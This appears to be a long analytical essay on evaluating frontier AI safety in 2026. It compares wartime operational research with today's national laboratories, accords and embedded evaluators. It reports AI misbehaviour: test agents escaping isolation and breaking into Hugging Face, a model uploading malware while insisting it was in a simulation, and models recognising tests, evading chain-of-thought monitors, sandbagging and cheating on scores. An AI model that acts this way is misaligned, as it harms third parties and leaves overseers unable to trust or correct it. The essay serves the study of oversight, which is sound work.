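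The case for a national laboratory has weaknesses. The acquisition rules require a body with the expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and the Federation names CAISI. With $10 million, no permanent director and several recent departures, CAISI would struggle to supervise a laboratory with ten times its budget. The Federation also wants the laboratory both to look for dangers in American AI products and to promote their export. If the laboratory found a serious flaw in a leading American model, it would be damaging a product it is supposed to help sell.

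### After the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord calls for risk assessments, internal checks and outside reviews. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that signing was voluntary, that the accord seems to have no legal force, and that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

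On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton talked about enforcement more than Trump did. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said on 17 October that the task force was considering whether to require developers to report incidents, and gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The Justice Department has its own task force, but its job is to coordinate law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

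Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. As Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to do the following by 31 December:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety
- announce a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways

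By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board meet to review compliance.

None of these commitments involves a public laboratory. The companies hire their auditors, whereas the government pays an FFRDC and forbids it to have conflicts of interest. The accord has the advantage of speed, since the companies gave themselves about three months from signing to hire auditors.

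### How well the form would suit AI safety

An FFRDC could pay more than the civil service, but probably not enough to match industry. The Federation says that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the limit on most federal salaries, and senior researchers five times the limit or more. If the limit is about $200,000, a team of 10 senior researchers and 40 new PhDs at industry rates would cost about $26 million a year (10 × $1 million + 40 × $400,000). That is most of the prototype laboratory's budget, before any spending on computing. The Federation replies that some researchers will accept less for the freedom to publish and to choose scientifically important problems, which is plausible, since some already leave companies for universities. The Radiation Laboratory also recruited on academic salaries, but its scientists had university posts to return to and wanted to help win the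 war.

The law would not give the laboratory the access it most needs, which is to models before their release. FFRDC access covers data belonging to the government and its suppliers. Coastal Command's section could see every combat report because the command owned them, but a frontier developer owns its model and training records. A developer that sells to the government is a supplier, but that would probably not oblige it to hand over an unreleased model. The laboratory would need either voluntary agreements like CAISI's or a new law. Its legal status would still help in negotiations, because a company has less to fear from an examiner that cannot compete with it for federal contracts and must be free of conflicts of interest.

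The laboratory would also have to protect the models from theft. The CAISI+ plan includes a small computer cluster secure enough to resist the most capable foreign governments, which partly explains the plan's high set-up cost. A prototype laboratory costing a few tens of millions a year could not afford such a cluster, and would have to test models on the developers' own computers or on machines at the Energy or Defense Department.

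The biggest drawback of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is how long it takes to set up. The Commerce Department published the first notice for its existing FFRDC, which works on cybersecurity, in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later, in September 2014. At that pace, if Commerce had issued a notice in July 2025, when the administration published its plan for AI, it would have chosen an operator in December 2026. The Radiation Laboratory had a radar working within ten weeks of its approval because MIT started work before it had a finished contract. Using existing centers would be faster, but those at the Defense Department would have to fit the work under an annual limit on staff time that already delays other projects.

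An FFRDC would be more independent of AI companies than an auditor they hire, but its independence from the government is less certain. A five-year agreement would have outlasted both of the directors CAISI lost in 2026, and a contractor's scientists would not work directly for the department's political appointees. But Congress votes on the money every year, and a sponsor that disliked the findings could order less work or decline to renew the agreement. The wartime sections faced the same problem over publication, since Larnder's rules let a command decide which of its scientists' reports could leave the building. The Federation promises researchers that they could publish, but it does not explain who would decide whether to publish a finding that embarrassed the department paying for it.

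## Safety teams inside AI companies

Only a frontier developer's own staff and the people it invites can look for dangers in its unreleased models. How well this works depends on what they are allowed to see and whether anyone acts on what they find.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account is one side of a dispute, but any safety team inside an AI company has to compete for computing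 power with the products that earn money.

### The teams and the people who decide

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI, which by then had spread its safety work over several groups. Anthropic had thirteen safety teams, one of them led by Leike, and Google DeepMind had seven. Safety staff made up under 5 per cent of employees at Anthropic and under 3 per cent at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These figures are rough because the review used only public information and about two hours of work per entry.

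All three companies have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The rules set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and safety staff test major models against them and write up the results. Like Blackett's scientists, the safety teams advise but do not make the final decision. Under the rules in force in 2025, an advisory group at OpenAI reviewed the results and made a recommendation to the chief executive or his delegate, who decided. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decided together, and at Google an internal governance body decided.

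### What outsiders could see before the summer of 2026

Since GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups tested, among other things, whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and hack computers. Groups that do such work for several companies include METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development.

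Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. It reported on 28 September that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model tampered, without being asked, with software that outside organisations relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. The public learned of these results 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

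Some outside work was not tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential details could appear in the public report.

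METR went further with Anthropic. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of one review, the second of which took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. So outside reviewers could at least follow a company's account of its risks closely enough to comment on its drafting.

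### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models with tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that work on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

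They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the end of the period they were to study. It limited them to seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. They could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI itself had added the question of whether the test's design had contributed. It had, because some 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were probably impossible by the permitted method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

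OpenAI first planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. For the first two visits, it gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions, which it had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. That sample could not show how many agents read the messages but did not join the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, and the investigators revised their report substantially. Outsiders who had received one batch of data by email would have been much less likely to learn what was missing from it.

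There was too much material for anyone to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. The work used about $400,000 of computing in six days, equal to 4 per cent of the annual budget of the US government's AI testing center. OpenAI provided the computing free, and the investigators took no payment.

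The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. One of the removals they marked concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which is the information someone looking for the cause would want first.

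OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so their work cannot count as a check on it.

OpenAI had already acted by then. On 18 August it said it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The outsiders' findings may have influenced these decisions, since they had been working on site, but remedies were outside their remit and nothing published shows whether the findings played a part. In late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause.

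### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest recent case of a company's own safety tests changing an expensive decision.

It is harder to say how often that would happen. OpenAI had just paused its training, and American regulators were investigating the industry, so another incident would have been unusually damaging. In a quieter month, the same test result might have led to a warning in the documentation instead. A company can also keep using a model internally after shelving its release, and the main model in the July attack was never meant for release.

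### The promise of employee-like access

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory testing by outsiders, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. On 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that because laws take time to pass, companies should act voluntarily in the meantime. His first step, which Anthropic would take alone, was to place independent evaluators permanently inside the company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

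The evaluators' terms were generous. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive details, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a regulator sends the bank's supervisors and the bank cannot ask them to leave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

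Within a week more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed an open letter on what such access should mean, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least the following:

- The evaluators have no other significant business with the company, and no payment depends on what they find.
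- Each company takes in several organisations, which can say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to a time-limited process for removing sensitive details, and can speak directly to the board.
- They have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings embarrass the company.
- They see what the company's senior staff would see when assessing the same risks.

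On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, or 40 times the budget of the American government's center. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, so Accenture would have trouble meeting the letter's first condition. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled standards for access or a system for funding.

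The next dispute was over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*, citing unnamed sources, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

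On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI named its evaluators, which it calls assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each evaluator has its own terms, some of which appear in the evaluators' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects others.

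| Evaluator | What it examines | A main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers (six staff for four months) | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
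| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks from early December) | It can publish nothing about models that exist only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's limit would have mattered in July. The main model in the attack existed only inside OpenAI, so an evaluator working under these terms could not have published its findings about that model. The full findings would have gone to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

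Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

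Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and linked the programme to the White House accord, which asked for less. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment than the one it got.

### Why people want safety teams on the inside

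Supporters of embedding first cite access. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially valuable, so outsiders should see the unpublished material and report their conclusions. Critics in the open letter accept the premise and ask for more access, which suggests that the dispute is over the terms of access.

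Internal teams can also start sooner. The Hugging Face investigators needed an agreement before they could begin, and by then the events were two weeks old. A team already working inside the company, with access to its systems, could have started the same day. It could also have monitored the earlier training, in which agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

Employees also know things that nobody writes down. An engineer may know that a test has been giving odd results for weeks and that nobody has had time to look into it. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots", and the letter asks for private conversations with them for the same reason. Apollo's rule on confirmation makes this knowledge less useful, since Apollo can use an employee's remark as a lead but may be unable to publish it. The rule exists because a casual remark can be wrong, and Apollo may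 say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Amodei makes a different case for doing safety research at frontier developers. In his September essay, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong and argued that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers without access to these models would have to study older or weaker ones, which may fail in different ways.

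Influence on decisions is the hardest benefit to demonstrate, but GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that internal staff can influence them. Transluce's terms give outsiders a route to OpenAI's board committee, but the committee does not have to make its response public.

### Objections, and what the companies reply

Employees depend on the company they criticise. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), he and Mikita Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

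No independent body has established who is right. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, have damaged the evaluators' work, because frank conversation is one of the main reasons for working on site.

Outside evaluators also depend on the company in another way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money, because there is no settled way to pay evaluators. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from OpenAI for these assessments, but they still use its computers and need its permission to return. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. The open letter proposes funding that would continue after an unwelcome report, but it does not say who would provide it.

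Commercial pressure also affects what a company is willing to disclose. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state cites 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control. No court has tested these allegations. Disclosure is difficult even for an honest company, because the details of how it trains a model can be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of why the model misbehaves.

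Critics say that safety work speeds up development, and they are partly right because the two overlap. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people correct models by adjusting their output, and at most companies the teams that prepare models for release do this work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment, which includes helping to debug training runs, looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He adds that Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of over $5 billion from OpenAI, which makes it less likely that Goodfire is doing this for the money.

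A version of the same objection applies to Anthropic as a whole. The company says it builds frontier models partly to set an example for others to follow. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this draws rivals into a race towards more powerful AI as well as one towards better practices, and that even the best practices are still far from adequate. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. This is his account of his own strategy, but Altman's pledge, made within days of Anthropic's, is a public example of the imitation he describes. However, the terms OpenAI offered two months later show that a rival can copy the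 announcement more fully than the practice.

Evaluators may also lend a company credibility it has not earned. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI should not have the final say over what assessors investigate, and objects to the company calling the assessments "collaborations". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Evaluators mainly guard against this by publishing their terms. Apollo insisted on the right to explain what it could not examine, and Transluce will use the AI Evaluator Forum's reporting standard. This helps careful readers, but many people will see only a headline that independent experts are inside the company.

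None of the four evaluators can stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model. Transluce has promised to list publicly what it asks to see, what OpenAI refuses, and how each refusal affects its own conclusions. The two sides plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

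## What the wartime cases share, and where alignment research differs

The evaluators now working inside AI companies have some of the access that Blackett demanded for his scientists. But his scientists also needed results they could score, and some had much better results to score than others.

| Work | What they measured | When they knew | How they checked | Who could act | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
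| Microwave radar | Range at which a set detected a target | Same day | Test flights and sea trials | The laboratory, then the services | Production sets performed differently, and one set sat in crates on Saipan |
| Anti-aircraft fire | Shells per aircraft destroyed | Each month | Wrecks on land, nothing at sea | Pile | Unchecked claims flattered the coastal guns |
| Depth charges | Share of attacks that sank a U-boat | Sometimes only after the war | Photographs, then German records | Coastal Command and the Admiralty | The shallow pistol took a year to arrive |
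| Search in the Bay of Biscay | Area searched per hour | Each month | Estimates of U-boats at sea | Coastal Command | The estimates were rough |
| Planned maintenance | Hours flown per aircraft | Within a five-month trial | Squadron records | Coastal Command | No comparison squadron |
| Convoy size | Ships lost per convoy | When the convoy arrived | Shipping records | The Admiralty | The change came after the worst losses |
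| Bomber losses | Aircraft that failed to return | Next morning | Counting aircraft | Harris | Nobody discovered the upward-firing guns |
| Bombing accuracy | Share of bombs near the target | After photographs, sometimes weeks later | Photographs | Harris | Accuracy did not show what the bombing achieved |
| Bombing of towns | People made homeless, and morale | 1945 | American survey | The government | People kept working |

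Operations improved quickly when scientists could measure results within weeks and agreed with the commander about the aim. When either condition was missing, as with the bombing of towns, years of work settled very little.

Coastal Command's operational research section could measure where depth charges fell, even though nobody could be sure of some sinkings until after the war. Where the charges fell was a good proxy for sinkings because experiments had shown roughly how close a charge had to explode to sink a submarine. No experiment had linked Bomber Command's accuracy to Germany's defeat in the same way.

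Meeting both conditions was not always enough. Everyone wanted Lancaster crews to escape, and the section could count those who did, but enlarging the hatch took about two years. A headquarters could change tactics overnight, but changing an aircraft already in production was harder. The table is a biased sample because most of these accounts came from people who were proud of the work, so studies that led nowhere are probably missing.

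### What a good test result leaves open

Most people at a frontier developer would agree that its models should not deceive users or break into other companies' computers, but it is harder to find out whether a model will do these things. Coastal Command eventually had ground truth, the actual outcomes it could check its measurements against, because each U-boat either came home or did not. For an AI model, the ground truth is how it behaves across everything people will use it for, including situations nobody has thought to test.

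Even tests that perfectly resemble real use can miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 0.3 per cent of cases has a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a single failure (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). If people then use it a million times, it will misbehave about 3,000 times.

A model can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. It would get full marks on any test with the coin in its usual place.

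Anthropic had a more serious surprise in 2026, when it found four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

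Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It then built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems.

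### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured it during a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and included no alignment exercises. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during this stage. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

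Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, it will misbehave in 8 per cent of them. If it recognises nine-tenths, it will misbehave in only 1 per cent. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how often the model recognises a test, and its written reasoning may not mention every case. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asks how far anyone can trust the other 80 per cent of cases if a model mentions the test in 20 per cent.

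In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like 89 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the weakest model and 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each their company's best. The benchmark measures how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

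The measurement is biased, a problem Blackett also met with the coastal batteries. Models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models. The writer's identity accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the scores, and mixing transcripts from several writers could change the ranking of the tested models.

It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted its remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying it is being tested has little effect on what a reasoning model does. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give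 an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Later training can make the evidence harder to interpret. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model falsifies readings that exceed a limit when it has to record them. The model misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of runs at the end of the o3 training stage and in 0.7 per cent by release. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it wrote reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing such reasoning down.

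U-boats also adapted to the methods used to find them, by carrying receivers that detected aircraft radar. But the Allies could still count the ships the U-boats sank, because those ships failed to arrive. An AI model's misbehaviour may leave no such evidence. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

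### Three scores for one model

Even a model's capability can be hard to measure. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

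METR (2026) got three results, depending on what it did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the range in the middle row reaches more than five years of full-time work. METR relied partly on scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

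METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR about it. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a test before release cannot determine whether they have without deep access to the company's internal systems. Coastal Command, by contrast, could take a rise in U-boat losses as good news.

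### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

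OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That figure alone is ambiguous, because flags would also halve if the two models behaved equally badly but the monitor caught 80 of every 100 bad actions by Sol and only 40 of every 100 by Astra. There is no evidence that Astra's monitoring deteriorated that much, and it also took fewer destructive actions in realistic tests of office and web tasks. Such actions are easier to observe than a model's reasons.

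Anthropic's incidents show how a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Monitors that watch and block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Researchers can create ground truth by putting a known flaw into a model and asking someone else to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with one model, and three of the four teams of investigators found the flaw.

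Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of this exercise in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of open models built on Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each version in 16 runs. It could make up to ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

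The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which generates many varied openings and has the model continue each as plain text. Each figure comes from 896 runs (56 × 16), so the researchers could compare tools far faster than Blackett could have compared tactics by waiting for aircraft to crash. They also found that a tool can produce good evidence on its own and still not help the investigator, which may use it too little or misread the results.

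The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool raised success above 80 per cent. When it had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared if the model had also received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these cases an accidental flaw would resemble. The scoring also makes the task easier than a real audit, in which an investigator does not know that there is a flaw to find and nine wrong guesses would be a serious problem.

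### Scoring repairs

Another approach is to choose failures that researchers can already measure and test who can reduce them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on ten such failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and saw the scores.

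The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model is honest in 40 per cent of cases and a method raises this to 70 per cent, the score is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The researchers combined several tests using the geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when a method does badly on one test. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

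For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not seen, and they worked on larger models. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

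Chen and colleagues checked whether the methods had damaged the models' other abilities, but the check would miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

The larger limitation is that researchers can score repairs only for failures they already know about. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them, yet become dangerous in more capable ones. They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

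### Will there be a second try?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether fixing today's models will prepare them for much more capable ones. According to Arb Research, the optimistic view assumes that progress is generally smooth, that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that a model is unlikely to deceive people successfully on its first attempt. If these assumptions hold, each generation's faults will appear while they are still small enough to fix. Amodei's case for taking longer to study current models relies on much the same idea.

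Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposing case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but people could not recover from the failure of an AI able to overpower them. Its makers would have to get it right the first time, using methods they had tested only on weaker systems.

The disagreement is about whether a dangerous model's faults would resemble those of its predecessors and show up in time. Anthropic's incidents partly support both sides. The company had seen milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in earlier models, but it had not learned from them how bad the behaviour could become.

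Before the raid on Cologne, Bomber Command's scientists could estimate collisions at a higher density of aircraft than anyone had flown, because they had a rule for how collisions rise with density. Alignment researchers have no comparable rule for how a model's misbehaviour changes as its abilities grow. Repeated testing and correction has a good record with faults that models display openly, but this is weak evidence that it would work on a model that can recognise a test and has a reason to hide what it would do.

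### When the advice is to wait

Most wartime scientists helped people use equipment sooner or more often, as the Radiation Laboratory did with its hand-built radar sets and Gordon did with his maintenance plan. A safety team may instead have to tell its employer not to release a model. The company can easily see the sales it loses and how far it falls behind competitors, but nobody can count the accidents that a delay prevented.

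Delays can also hold up safety work. After OpenAI tightened security for Astra, it kept a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment jobs first.
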